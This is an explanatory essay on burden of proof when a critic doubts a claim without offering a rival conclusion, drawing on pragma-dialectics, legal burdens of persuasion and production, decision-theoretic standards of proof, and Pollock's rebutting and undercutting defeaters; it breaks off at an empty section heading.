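# Burden of proof when a critic contests a case without offering a rival conclusion

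## Doubting a claim and denying it

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim to the required standard or lose the point. The term comes from Roman law, which required the prosecutor to speak first and give arguments for the charge (van Eemeren et al., *The Opening Stage*). Argumentation theorists, who study how people try to settle disagreements by giving reasons, apply the term to arguments of every kind. They usually describe an argument as an exchange between a proponent, who makes a claim and argues for it, and a critic, who questions or attacks the proponent's case.

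A critic can say that a claim is false, or only that its proponent has failed to establish it. A defence lawyer often does only the second. So does a journal referee who finds a gap in a proof, or an outside reviewer who finds that the evidence does not support an AI company's argument that its system is safe to release. The proponent's natural reply is to ask the critic what she thinks is true instead. Whether she owes him an answer depends a good deal on which of the two things she said.

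### Three attitudes and three moves

Someone who considers a claim that is either true or false can accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. To reject the claim is to accept its negation, and to suspend judgement is to accept neither. In conversation, people assert what they accept, deny what they reject, and question what they are undecided about. The technical term for this questioning is usually a challenge, meaning a demand that the other person support the claim. A critic can also challenge a claim that she privately accepts, to test the case for it.

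English makes the middle attitude awkward to express. "She doesn't believe p" can mean either that she lacks the belief or that she believes p is false. If her beliefs are consistent, believing p is false implies not believing p, but the reverse doesn't hold, because someone who has never thought about p also lacks the belief. Yet people regularly use the sentence in the stronger sense. Someone who says "I don't believe it will rain" normally means that they expect it to stay dry. So listeners can easily think that a critic who says she is unconvinced is denying the claim.

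People sometimes confuse "you have not shown p" with "p is false". Suppose a man says, on the strength of a feeling, that a sealed jar holds an odd number of coins, and his neighbour has a feeling that the number is even. A critic can correctly tell both men "you have not shown that", even though one of them is right. Her reply is about their reasons, so it is correct whatever the jar contains. But she would contradict herself if she told both men that their claims were false, and to say it to either of them she would need some information about the coins.

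### Bruce, Wilma and the test tube

*The burden of criticism* (Van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) uses an invented dialogue to show how many positions lie between agreement and contradiction. Bruce says that a certain test tube contains no living organism. Wilma asks why not. Bruce answers that there is no phosphorus in it, and Wilma asks whether he is sure. He is relying on the common assumption in biology that all life is built from carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulfur.

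"Are you sure?" challenges Bruce's statement about phosphorus, and he now has to support it. Wilma has not said that there is phosphorus in the tube, let alone that anything in there is alive.

The simplest way for Wilma to challenge Bruce's main claim is to ask, "Why is there not a living organism in this test-tube?" Van Laar and Krabbe call this a pure challenge. It asks for an argument without indicating what sort of argument would satisfy her. She can be more helpful by naming a possibility that worries her, such as arsenic taking the place of phosphorus. This is a bound challenge, and it tells Bruce what he has to rule out, but it doesn't commit Wilma to a theory about arsenic. Van Laar and Krabbe explain why using the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's idea of a "cautious assertion", written †P, which means that P is compatible with everything the other person has maintained or conceded.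 Both †P and †not-P can hold at once, as they do for the odd and even numbers of coins in the jar, whereas P and not-P cannot. If Wilma's point about arsenic is a cautious assertion, she has identified a gap in Bruce's case without making any claim about the chemistry of the tube.

Suppose she says "I don't think so" instead. Van Laar and Krabbe treat this as a weak denial, meaning that as far as Bruce has shown, or is likely to be able to show, there may still be life in the tube. A weak denial goes further than a challenge because it includes a prediction that Bruce will probably not convince her. But this prediction concerns the debate, so if Bruce won her over with a better test, she would have been wrong about his prospects without having said anything false about microbes. The short wording is risky, though, because, as noted above, many listeners will take "I don't think so" to mean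 that she thinks the tube contains life. A critic who wants to make only the weak denial does better to use the long version.

Finally, Wilma can say "You're wrong: There is life in this tube." This is a strong denial, which is what people normally mean by "denial". It still challenges Bruce to defend his claim, but it also gives Wilma a claim of her own, which she has to try to defend if Bruce asks. She might be able to, for instance by telling him that she put in some microbes that can live on arsenic. If she can't, she loses that point, but this doesn't establish Bruce's claim, since, as van Laar and Krabbe remark in a footnote, a failed defence of one claim does not imply that its negation can be defended successfully.

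What Bruce may fairly ask in return depends on these differences. If Wilma has denied his statement about phosphorus, he may ask, "Why would there be any phosphorus in this tube?", which requests an argument that he is wrong. Van Laar and Krabbe consider this request inappropriate if she has merely challenged the statement, since a challenge does not commit her to the opposite. He can still ask why she doubts him, which requests an explanation rather than a proof.

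### Mixed and non-mixed disputes

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in the Netherlands from the 1970s, classifies disagreements by this difference. The theory treats argument as a procedure for testing standpoints, which are positions that people have publicly taken on claims. In a non-mixed dispute, one party has a standpoint and the other doubts it. In a mixed dispute, the parties have opposite standpoints. Bruce and Wilma's dispute starts as non-mixed and becomes mixed when Wilma says that there is life in the tube.

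Only the mixed dispute puts a burden of proof on both parties. The theory assigns burdens by the obligation-to-defend rule, under which whoever advances a standpoint may not refuse to defend it when asked. A doubter has not advanced a standpoint, so the rule does not apply. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, conclude that critical questions carry no burden of proof, however serious they are. In a mixed dispute the rule applies to each standpoint, so each party has a separate and full burden for his or her own claim. Wilma's announcement that there is life in the tube therefore leaves Bruce as obliged to defend his claim as he was before.

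Ordinary quarrels are often mixed, meaning that both sides have a standpoint to defend. In *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002) give the example of someone who finds a vase broken and says to another person, "You dropped it!" The other replies, "I did not!" and the accuser says, "Make me believe you didn't." Van Eemeren and Houtlosser argue that this demand is still out of order, because an accusation upsets the terms on which the two were dealing with each other, and whoever upsets those terms has to defend their standpoint first.

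People can misrepresent which sort of dispute they are in, and either side may gain from doing so. A proponent gains by treating a doubter as an opponent with a standpoint. Van Eemeren et al. give an example in which one person says that newspaper journalists are becoming less objective, a second asks how that is, and the first replies that the second should then explain why they are just as objective as they used to be. The first person has asked her to defend a claim she never made and avoided defending his own. Their real cases are less blatant. In 1981 a former Dutch minister told a magazine that bank robberies had probably paid for recent squatters' protests. He added that he could not prove it and that it was not his responsibility to find out, but under the obligation-to-defend rule that responsibility was his alone.

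A critic can use a version of this trick by presenting a negative standpoint as mere doubt, which Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also count as a fallacy. Suppose a critic spends an hour arguing that the tube is full of microbes. If she then says, when asked for her evidence, that she was only raising questions, she has evaded a burden she had taken on. An honest doubter can protect herself by saying at the start that she takes no position on the claim and wants to hear the reasons for it.

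There is some evidence that people without training in argumentation theory recognise the proponent's version as unfair. Van Eemeren et al. asked 39 students to judge the reasonableness of 48 short dialogues. Twelve were sound, and in the other 36 the proponent committed a fallacy, shifting the burden of proof in twelve, insulting the other speaker in twelve, and accusing the other speaker of inconsistency in twelve. The sound dialogues scored 4.51 on average and the fallacious ones 2.97, with higher scores meaning more reasonable. The students judged shifting the burden to be about as unreasonable as a direct personal attack. The sample is small, and Van Eemeren et al. point out that the students may have been marking down rudeness, since in each burden-shifting dialogue someone asks politely for a reason and gets a counter-attack.

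### Two bad inferences

Confusing doubt with denial leads to two errors of reasoning. One, called the argument from fallacy, is to infer that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad. Suppose Wilma proves that some microbes can use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Bruce's argument then fails, because the absence of phosphorus no longer shows the absence of life. But the tube may still be sterile, perhaps because a colleague boiled it an hour ago. Anybody can make up a bad argument for a true claim (Paris is in France because its name has five letters), so if bad arguments refuted their conclusions, any true claim could be refuted. The pragma-dialectical rule for ending a discussion requires only that a proponent whose defence fails retract his standpoint. After Bruce retracts, nobody is asserting that the tube is lifeless, but it does not follow that anybody should assert that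 it contains life.

The other error, the argument from ignorance, is to infer that a claim is true because nobody has refuted it, or false because nobody has proved it. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) opens with two examples: nobody has ever proved that God does not exist, so God exists; and nobody has ever proved that God exists, so God does not exist. The arguments have the same form, so anyone who relies on one has to explain what is wrong with the other. The paper reports van Eemeren and Grootendorst's view that the inference involves two mistakes. First, a critic who has successfully challenged a claim acts as though she had defended its opposite, which would have required arguments of her own. Second, she assumes that a discussion must end in a yes or a no, when the parties can also end it with no standpoint at all.

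John Locke gave the argument from ignorance its Latin name (*argumentum ad ignorantiam*) in 1690, but he used it for a slightly different move, which critics without a rival view will recognise. ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance*, an online entry from a French research laboratory, quotes his definition, in which a debater requires his adversary "to admit what they allege as a proof or to assign a better". Locke objected that my not knowing a better way does not prove that you have found the right one.

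The null hypothesis is typically the assumption that there is no real difference between the groups under study. When a significance test finds no convincing difference, researchers write that they "fail to reject" the null hypothesis rather than that it is true, which guards against the modern version of the error. *Presumptive Reasoning And The Pragmatics Of Assent* (1998) notes the parallel with the logicians' warning about arguments from ignorance. It regards the phrase as something of a circumlocution, though, since in its view researchers do in practice presume that there is no difference until the data force them to give that up.

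### When finding nothing is evidence

Failing to find something can be evidence that it isn't there. If Wilma looks for an elephant in her kitchen and sees none, she has excellent evidence that there is no elephant in the kitchen. The philosopher of law Tuzet (2015) distinguishes the mere absence of evidence from the negative evidence that a test or search provides. Bruce has no evidence of phosphorus in a tube he never tested. If he runs a good test and it comes out negative, he still has no evidence of phosphorus, but he now has negative evidence from the test.

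*Conceptualizing fallacies* draws on the philosopher Douglas Walton to explain when a failed search for evidence counts against a claim. His example is the argument that the pesticide quintozene is not harmful to human beings because nobody has proved that it is. Walton thinks this can be a reasonable argument, because it rests partly on what scientists learned from experiments. An unstated premise makes it reasonable: if quintozene were harmful, the evidence would have turned up. With that premise, the argument is logically valid: if X were so, there would be evidence of X; there is none; so X is not so. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on whether the premise is true. In the case of God, no comparable premise is available unless somebody can say what the evidence would look like and who has searched for it.

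In practice the premise is true only with some probability, and a little arithmetic shows how much that matters. Let π be the probability that there is phosphorus in the tube before Bruce runs his test, and let d be the probability that the test detects phosphorus if it is there. Assume that the test never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the probability that there is phosphorus in the tube is

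π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

Suppose Bruce starts at even odds, so that π is 0.5. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.09 if his test detects phosphorus nine times in ten when it is present, but only to about 0.47 if it does so one time in ten. Wilma's "Are you sure?" is therefore a good question if Bruce's method is too insensitive to detect the phosphorus in a few hundred cells.

The same reasoning applies to a search for arguments. If many able people have tried for years to prove p, and a proof would probably have been easy to find if p were true, then their failure is some evidence against p. But a critic who reasons this way relies on a premise about how good the search was, and finding a flaw in one person's argument does not establish that premise. She is also now arguing that p is false rather than merely doubting it, so she must defend the premise if someone challenges it.

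Some cases don't fit Walton's condition neatly. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that an argument from ignorance can be cogent even when the claim could be true without being known to be true. Walton himself discusses a gun that nobody has checked, and considers it reasonable to handle it as if it were loaded. *Conceptualizing fallacies* objects that he has switched criteria here, from what a search would have revealed to how bad the consequences of a mistake would be, and that he gives no rule for when each applies. The objection is fair, but the example is less troubling if one separates belief from action. Someone who picks up the gun carefully has decided how to treat it, and need not believe that it is loaded. Similarly, Van Eemeren and Grootendorst say that a court that acquits for lack of evidence has concluded that the prosecution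 did not prove guilt, not that the defendant is innocent. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser allow that when somebody has to decide or act at once, the only justifiable course may be to proceed as if a failed defence had established the opposite.

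## Who has to prove what, and to what standard

A person who merely doubts a claim has no standpoint to defend, but she can still lose an argument by staying silent at the wrong moment. Courts have unusually clear rules about this because they must decide even when the evidence is inconclusive. Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three obligations that lawyers often treat as one.

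The burden of persuasion, which this report has so far called the burden of proof, requires a party in court to convince whoever decides the facts, usually a jury or a judge, by the end of the case. The burden of production requires much less, only enough evidence for the court to consider an issue at all. Some lawyers require only a "scintilla" of evidence, and others require enough that reasonable people could disagree about the issue.

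Legal rules assign both of these burdens, but nobody assigns the tactical burden, which is the practical need to answer. A party has it whenever they would probably lose the point if the exchange stopped now.

### A killing and a plea of self-defence

Prakken and Sartor's main example is a murder trial under the rule that intentional killing is murder unless the killer acted in self-defence. The prosecutor has the burdens of production and persuasion for both the killing and the intent. The defence has the burden of producing some evidence of self-defence, because nobody can expect a prosecutor to rebut every possible excuse in advance. Once the defence has done so, the prosecutor has the burden of persuading the jury that the accused did not act in self-defence.

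The prosecutor first shows that the accused killed the victim and meant to. If the trial stopped here, the jury would probably convict, so the defence now has the tactical burden. It also has the burden of production on self-defence. The prosecutor still has the burden of persuasion.

Suppose the defence calls a witness who says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. The judge must decide whether reasonable people who knew only this could disagree about self-defence. If they couldn't, the defence has not met its burden of production, and it loses on self-defence before the jury considers it. If they could, the defence has met that burden, which plays no further part in the trial. The jury might now acquit, so the tactical burden passes to the prosecutor, who also has to persuade the jury that there was no self-defence.

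The prosecutor calls a second witness, who says that the accused had time to run away. If this is likely to convince the jury that the accused's life was not in danger, the tactical burden goes back to the defence. The defence then shows that the second witness is a friend of the victim, which makes her unreliable, and the tactical burden returns to the prosecutor.

The tactical burden has shifted between the two sides four times, but the burden of persuasion has stayed with the side that had it before anyone gave evidence. Prakken and Sartor think that people who say the burden of production shifts back and forth have confused it with the tactical burden.

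The last thing the defence did is what a critic without a rival conclusion typically does. It added nothing to the evidence about the knife, and only gave the jury a reason to distrust a witness. If that leaves a reasonable doubt, the jury should acquit, and it need not believe that the accused acted in self-defence. (Whether a defendant sometimes needs an alternative story is a further question.)

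Prakken and Sartor model the trial as a game in which a proponent makes an argument and an opponent attacks it. An argument is "in" if every counterargument to it is "out", and "out" if at least one counterargument is "in". One can see who is winning by working backwards from the most recent move. The defence's final move, an attack on the second witness, is unanswered and therefore in. Her testimony is then out, so the argument for self-defence is in and the argument for murder is out. Without that attack, her testimony would be in, self-defence out, and murder in.

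A proponent needs stronger arguments than an opponent, because the proponent's replies have to remove doubt, while the opponent's only have to raise it. Suppose two equally credible witnesses contradict each other about whether there was a knife, and nothing else helps settle it. Prakken and Sartor call such a conclusion "defensible", meaning that a rational judge would be convinced neither that it is true nor that it is false. A defensible conclusion isn't enough for the party with the burden of persuasion, who needs a "justified" one, supported by an argument that survives every attack.

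The standard of proof determines how much stronger one argument must be to defeat another outright. Under the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, the stronger argument wins even if it is only slightly stronger. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an argument wins outright only if a jury considering only the two arguments would certainly accept its conclusion.

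### Where doubt is not enough

Legal rules can also give the party resisting the main claim the burden of persuasion on some points. Prakken and Sartor describe a plaintiff who says he has a contract with the defendant because he made her an offer and she accepted it. If she denies accepting and he calls two witnesses who say she did, she has to respond to their testimony, but this is only a tactical burden. He loses if she raises enough doubt in the court about whether she accepted.

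Suppose instead that she says she was insane when she accepted. Insanity is a legal exception to the rule about contracts, and in civil cases the party who relies on an exception generally has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. If she brings no evidence of insanity, the judge must rule that she was sane. If she brings some and the evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff still wins. Evenly balanced evidence of self-defence, by contrast, would have been enough for an acquittal in the murder trial.

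So the same defendant only needs to raise doubt about whether she accepted the offer, but has to prove she was insane. Prakken and Sartor present these allocations as general rules, which courts sometimes set aside for reasons such as fairness.

A critic who doubts a claim may also have to say so. According to Prakken and Sartor, judges in Dutch and Italian civil cases must accept a factual claim that the other side doesn't contest, even if nobody has given evidence for it.

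### Presumptions and default outcomes

Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, brought the idea of presumption from law into the study of rhetoric. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) quote his 1828 definition in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*. Whately wrote that a presumption in favour of a claim means "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that the claim stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it, not "a preponderance of probability in its favour".

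Whately's definition separates who has to argue from what is likely. A judge who thinks most defendants are guilty can still presume each one innocent. Similarly, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that courts applying the presumption of innocence act as if the accused were innocent without taking a position on whether he is.

People who have a presumption on their side can give it up needlessly. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, reports Whately's comparison of such people to an army that could easily hold its fort but marches out to fight in the open and loses. Walton's own example is a member of parliament who asks why the government has made his constituents the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government's spokesman replies that it is doing its best to retrain people. This makes it sound as though he agrees that the cutbacks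 were savage and unacceptable, so he would have done better to ask for evidence that they were.

If neither side succeeds, the presumption also decides the outcome. In another of Walton's cases, a woman wants compensation for the loss of a dress she says she left at a dry cleaner's, but she has lost the receipt. The cleaner's books contain no record of the dress, but this doesn't prove she never brought it in. The judge rules for the cleaner because the burden of proof is on the customer. If the burden had been on the cleaner, she might have won on the same evidence.

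Scottish law traditionally had a verdict of "not proven" alongside "guilty" and "not guilty". Like an acquittal for lack of evidence, it left open what had happened. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, writing when Scotland seemed likely to abolish the verdict, explains that officially the accused went free without punishment whether the verdict was "not proven" or "not guilty". The informal consequences could differ, since the public might draw different conclusions from the two verdicts.

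### Setting the standard by the costs of error

Decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty, explains why a criminal conviction should need more proof than a claim for an unpaid bill in terms of how bad the possible mistakes are. Let P(p) be the probability that a claim p is true, given the evidence. Let C1 measure how bad it is to accept p when it is false, and C2 how bad it is to reject p when it is true. "Accepting" p means acting on it, and "rejecting" p means only declining to act on it, so someone can reject p while suspending judgement about whether it is true. Assume for simplicity that correct decisions do no harm.

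The expected cost of accepting p is then (1 − P(p))C1, and the expected cost of rejecting it is P(p)C2. Accepting p is at least as good as rejecting it when

(1 − P(p))C1 ≤ P(p)C2.

Adding P(p)C1 to both sides gives C1 ≤ P(p)(C1 + C2), so one should accept p only if

P(p) ≥ C1/(C1 + C2).

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the bar for accepting it is a probability of 0.5, which fits the civil standard of the balance of probabilities. Dare and Kingsbury quote a legal saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. If this means that a false conviction is a hundred times as bad as a false acquittal, the bar for conviction is 100/101, or about 0.99.

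Let p be the claim that a ladder, a bridge or an AI system is safe. Suppose that relying on it when it is unsafe means a loss of 99, and that failing to use it when it is safe means a loss of 1. The bar for accepting p is then a probability of 0.99. If the proponent's evidence gives p a probability of 0.995, the expected loss is 0.005 × 99, or about 0.5, from accepting p and about 1 from rejecting it, so he has met his burden. Then a critic finds a fault in his evidence, and the probability drops to 0.97. The expected loss from accepting p rises to 0.03 × 99, or about 3, while the expected loss from rejecting it is still about 1, so he no longer meets his burden.

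The critic has won without arguing that the thing is unsafe. She may even agree that it is very probably safe, since a probability of 0.97 is odds of about 32 to 1. The proponent started at 199 to 1 and needed 99 to 1, so a critic can bring him below the required standard by discrediting a test that had slightly more than doubled the odds. To make it more likely than not that the thing is unsafe, she would have to cut the odds by a factor of more than 199.

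The proponent can reply that her objection lowers the probability less than she thinks, leaving it above 0.99. He can also argue that she has misjudged how bad each mistake would be. If relying on an unsafe ladder were only nine times as bad as leaving a safe one unused, the threshold would be 0.9, and a probability of 0.97 would be enough. But he can't answer her by pointing out that she hasn't shown the ladder to be unsafe, because the decision doesn't depend on that.

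This formula is difficult to use in court because, as Prakken and Sartor point out, reliable probabilities for legal evidence are usually unavailable. A high probability also doesn't always seem to be enough. Suppose an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian, and one company runs 80% of the buses in town. The probability that the company's bus did it is then 0.8, well above 0.5, but many people think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone.

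Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, proposes that a court should find a defendant guilty exactly when it is rational to believe he is guilty. Günther draws on a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, which requires a rational belief to keep a high probability when compatible new information comes in. On this account, a critic can win without showing that the defendant is innocent, as long as belief in his guilt is not yet rational.

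*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* interprets the civil burden as a ratio of probabilities instead. This avoids a puzzle about claims with several parts. Suppose the offer and the acceptance in the contract case are independent and each has a probability of 0.7. The plaintiff has shown that each part is more likely than not, but the probability that both happened is only 0.49. He does better if the court compares his account with specific rivals. The probability of an offer without acceptance, for example, is 0.21, so his account is more than twice as probable. But a ratio test needs a rival account to compare with his, which makes it less favorable to a critic who offers none.

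### Do ordinary discussions need a threshold?

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford accept the link between burdens of proof and decisions. They say a burden makes sense where there is "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted" (quoted by Aijaz and colleagues), and they conclude that argumentation theorists have made too much of the burden of proof. A court needs a threshold because it has to act. People discussing a question often just want to know how much an argument should change their confidence, and then it may not matter whether their confidence passes a particular level.

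If it makes no difference whether someone accepts p, C1 and C2 in the formula have no values, so there is no standard of proof for p to meet. A critic who lowers the probability of p from 0.8 to 0.7 has still weakened the case for p, but there is no answer to whether she has won.

Hahn and Oaksford also deny that the burden of proof can explain what is wrong with bad arguments from ignorance. For example, the value of Bruce's negative test for phosphorus as evidence depends on how sensitive the test is, but his burden of proof is the same regardless. So something other than the burden must explain why some of these arguments are better than others.

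Some writers complain of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to everyday argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies with an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will keep his money unless he is convinced that the investment would be profitable, so A has the burden of persuasion. B does not have to show that the investment would lose money and may not have to say anything, but silence is risky because even a weak argument from A might convince M.

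*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* continues the story with a dialogue. A says that an expert town planner expects property values in the area to rise, and B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A admits this but says that many other experts agree. B's remark serves the same purpose as the defence's attack on the second witness in the murder trial, and neither B nor the defence needs a rival conclusion.

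The example shows that burdens of persuasion exist outside courts. But it doesn't refute Hahn and Oaksford, who expect a threshold in cases like this one, where M has to decide what to do with his money. If A and B were chatting about property prices and nobody was about to invest, it would be much less clear that either could win by default.

### Are uneven burdens legitimate outside law?

Dare and Kingsbury think that uneven burdens of proof are exceptional, and that they are legitimate only if they serve the purpose of the exchange. If the purpose is to find the truth, they argue, a presumption usually gets in the way, because it lets one view stand with less evidence than its competitors need.

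Courts have uneven burdens even though they care about the facts. Dare and Kingsbury explain this by arguing that courts care more about protecting rights. In 2002 a New Zealand court dismissed a charge of marijuana possession against Chris Fowlie, who led a group campaigning to reform the marijuana laws, because the police had found the drug in his pocket during an illegal search. Dare and Kingsbury say that a court that cared only about the truth could have used the evidence and recommended separate proceedings against the police. Formal debates have uneven burdens for a different reason. An adjudicator can't penalise a team's factual error unless the other team points it out. This rule is useful for testing debating skill, but it makes debates a bad way to learn about the topic.

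Safety is another of their exceptions. A handyman who has come to clean the gutters of a two-storey house finds his ladder is too short, and the owner offers him another. The owner has to show that the ladder is safe, because an unnecessary refusal does much less harm than a fall. In the terms used above, C1 is far larger than C2. As Aijaz and colleagues note, the handyman can refuse to climb without believing that the ladder is unsafe.

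Dare and Kingsbury give a medical example of an uneven burden of proof that did harm. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. The Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence in 1983 that a bacterium was involved. That year the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's submission to its annual meeting, one of eight it turned down out of 67. A trial in 1988 supported the bacterial theory, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had treated the acid theory as the default and demanded too much evidence for the bacterial theory.

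They concede that the ulcer example is less clear than it looks. According to one critic of the usual story, the existing treatment was safe and healed about 95% of patients within several weeks, while the proposed antibiotics had side effects. A doctor could reasonably want strong evidence before changing a prescription. That justifies caution about treatment, but both sides of the scientific question of what causes ulcers could still have been held to the same standard of evidence.

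Dare and Kingsbury argue that new and established theories need the same amount of support, but that supporters of the established theory have usually collected most of theirs already. They allow a few uneven burdens of proof where these help people find the truth. Taxpayers, for example, have to prove their income because they have the records. The buyer of a used car has to check it for faults, even though the seller knows more about it, because the seller has a motive to hide them.

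#### Having evidence and giving it

Aijaz and colleagues agree with part of this but think Dare and Kingsbury have overlooked a second kind of burden. They distinguish an attitudinal burden, which is a requirement to have enough evidence for one's position, from a dialectical burden, which is a requirement to provide that evidence in a discussion. They compare this to the difference between needing a visa to be in a country and having to show it to somebody.

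They hold that attitudinal burdens are uneven only when there is what they call an expected utility imbalance, roughly, when one mistake would be worse than the other. The ladder is such a case. They contrast it with a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches an unexpected fork in the road. Going left by mistake is as bad as going right, so C1 equals C2, and the evidence for either direction has to meet the same standard.

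If truth is the only aim, they argue, attitudinal burdens are always even, because whatever raises the probability of p lowers the probability of not-p by the same amount. This doesn't quite follow from the arithmetic, because someone could consistently demand a probability of 0.9 before believing p and only 0.6 before believing not-p. If that is unreasonable, it is because a person who cares only about truth has no reason to mind falsely believing p more than falsely believing not-p.

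Dialectical burdens are different, because people have limited time. If a stranger says his name is Chris, making him prove it would usually waste time, and anyone who doubts him should say why. If someone says the Crimean War was faked, it is sensible to ask for his evidence before searching the archives for a refutation. Astronomers can rely on the Earth being slightly flattened at the poles without repeating the old arguments for it each time, but they still need good evidence, and it has to meet the same standard as the evidence of anyone who disagrees.

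The philosopher Michael Rescorla objects to this. He says that if someone challenges my claim to have a physical body, she owes me an explanation of what she would accept, but I still have to defend my claim if we are going to reason about it. Aijaz and colleagues reply that in an ordinary conversation my obligation is very light until she explains this. They grant that it may be substantial in a discussion about metaphysics, where the question is serious.

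They also accept that the burden can depend on whom one is trying to convince. The pianist Edward Steuermann once met a man who had written an essay to show that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said he did so himself, and the man told him he was lying. Onlookers who want to know the truth can take Steuermann's word for it. But if he and the man want to reach agreement, Steuermann has to offer some support, which he could easily do by playing from memory if there were a piano in the room.

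Much of the disagreement with Dare and Kingsbury is therefore about how to use the word "burden". Both sides would say that an established theory needs as much evidence as its rivals, and that its supporters often have less work left to do. Dare and Kingsbury call this an equal burden that is easier to meet, while Aijaz and colleagues call it a lighter dialectical burden. A critic without a rival view can accept either description. She may have to say why she doubts something everyone else takes for granted, but it doesn't follow that she has to prove the opposite.

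#### Borrowing the rules for philosophy

Philosophers often claim that the burden of proof is on their opponents. Cargile observes in *On the Burden of Proof* that the phrase originally referred to something a judge determined. Philosophers have no judge, so they need some other way to assign burdens. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) considers rules based on the form of a claim, degree of belief, and consequences. He concludes that they all fail, and that this makes it hard to see how to resolve many of the most important philosophical issues.

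Examples from the older debate show that a rule for assigning the burden of proof can place it on both sides. A rule about form might put the burden on whoever makes the affirmative claim. In a dialogue by George Berkeley, Philonous uses this rule against Hylas, who intends to go on believing in matter until someone gives him a good reason not to. But Philonous also makes an affirmative claim, that everything is either a mind or an idea in a mind. William Lycan proposes a subtler rule, which puts the burden on anyone who says that something is necessarily true. He uses it to defend compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism could both be true. On a standard logic of possibility, however, whatever is possible is necessarily possible, so the compatibilist is also committed to a necessary truth.

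A rule about degree of belief might set a presumption in favour of what nearly everyone believes. Thomas Reid favoured such beliefs when he said that the principles of common sense need no proof. But nearly everyone can be wrong, as doctors were about ulcers. If wide agreement is evidence for a claim, one can weigh it with the other evidence and do without the presumption.

A rule about consequences would need values for C1 and C2, and it is hard to say how bad it is to be wrong about free will. In ethics, how bad an error is can depend on the answer to the disputed question. For example, how bad it would be to conclude wrongly that eating animals is permissible depends on how much animals matter, which is a large part of what people are arguing about.

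The best reply is probably that philosophy can manage without defaults. Dare and Kingsbury hold that in the search for truth "the burden of proof is on all of us alike", so anyone who takes a position should give reasons for it. People who find the reasons on both sides inadequate can suspend judgement. This leaves many questions unresolved, as Sinnott-Armstrong fears, but philosophers, unlike juries, can usually wait for a better argument.

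## Defeaters: attacking a conclusion, a premise or an inference

An objection can count against an argument's conclusion, against a premise, or against the step from the premises to the conclusion. Bruce argues that a test tube contains no life because it contains no phosphorus, and Wilma could object in any of these ways. If she has seen something swimming in the tube, she has evidence that it contains life, and so a reason to think his conclusion is false. The other two objections don't provide evidence of life. If he tested for phosphorus with an expired chemical, she has a reason to doubt his premise. And if some microbes can live on arsenic instead, a lack of phosphorus doesn't show a lack of life. Epistemologists call all these reasons defeaters because they remove or weaken an argument's support for its conclusion.

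### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can make it unreasonable to accept the conclusion even though the premises are still true. The word came into philosophy from law. In 1949 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of an exception, such as the insanity plea described above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts that the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm then applied the idea to perception. If something looks red to me, I may presume that it is red, but not after I learn that all the light around me is red.

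John Pollock, another American philosopher, turned Chisholm's idea into a general theory. He distinguished conclusive reasons, which entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which support their conclusions without entailing them. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) defines two kinds of defeater for a prima facie reason. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason for denying that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true.

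In his favourite example, P is "x looks red" and Q is "x is red". Suppose I learn that a red lamp is shining on x, and that red light can make things look red when they aren't. I can no longer reasonably infer from x's appearance that x is red. But I have no reason to think that x is some other colour, because red things look red in red light too. The lamp is therefore an undercutting defeater, whereas a "white" label on x would be a rebutting one.

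The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in the given case. The doubt is about that case, so someone who mentions the lamp can still think that looks are normally a good guide to colour. Pollock published several versions of his theory, including a paper in 1987 and a book in 1995. According to *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, he repeatedly changed his mind about how to work out which arguments win but kept this pair of defeaters throughout.

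Only rebutting defeaters are evidence that a belief is false, though people often define all defeaters that way. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* corrects this definition with an example. I have seen many white swans and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells me that some swans are not white, which rebuts my conclusion. Then Simon, whom I consider very reliable, tells me that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is a reason not to rely on Herbert. It is not a reason to doubt that Herbert made the claim, or to think the claim false, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. If every defeater were evidence of falsity, Simon's remark would be evidence that all swans are white.

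Pollock also notes that rebutting defeat, unlike undercutting defeat, is symmetrical. Herbert's testimony is a reason against my conclusion about swans, and the white swans I have seen are a reason against his. But what Herbert says about swans is no reason to reject what Simon says about Herbert.

### Attacking a premise

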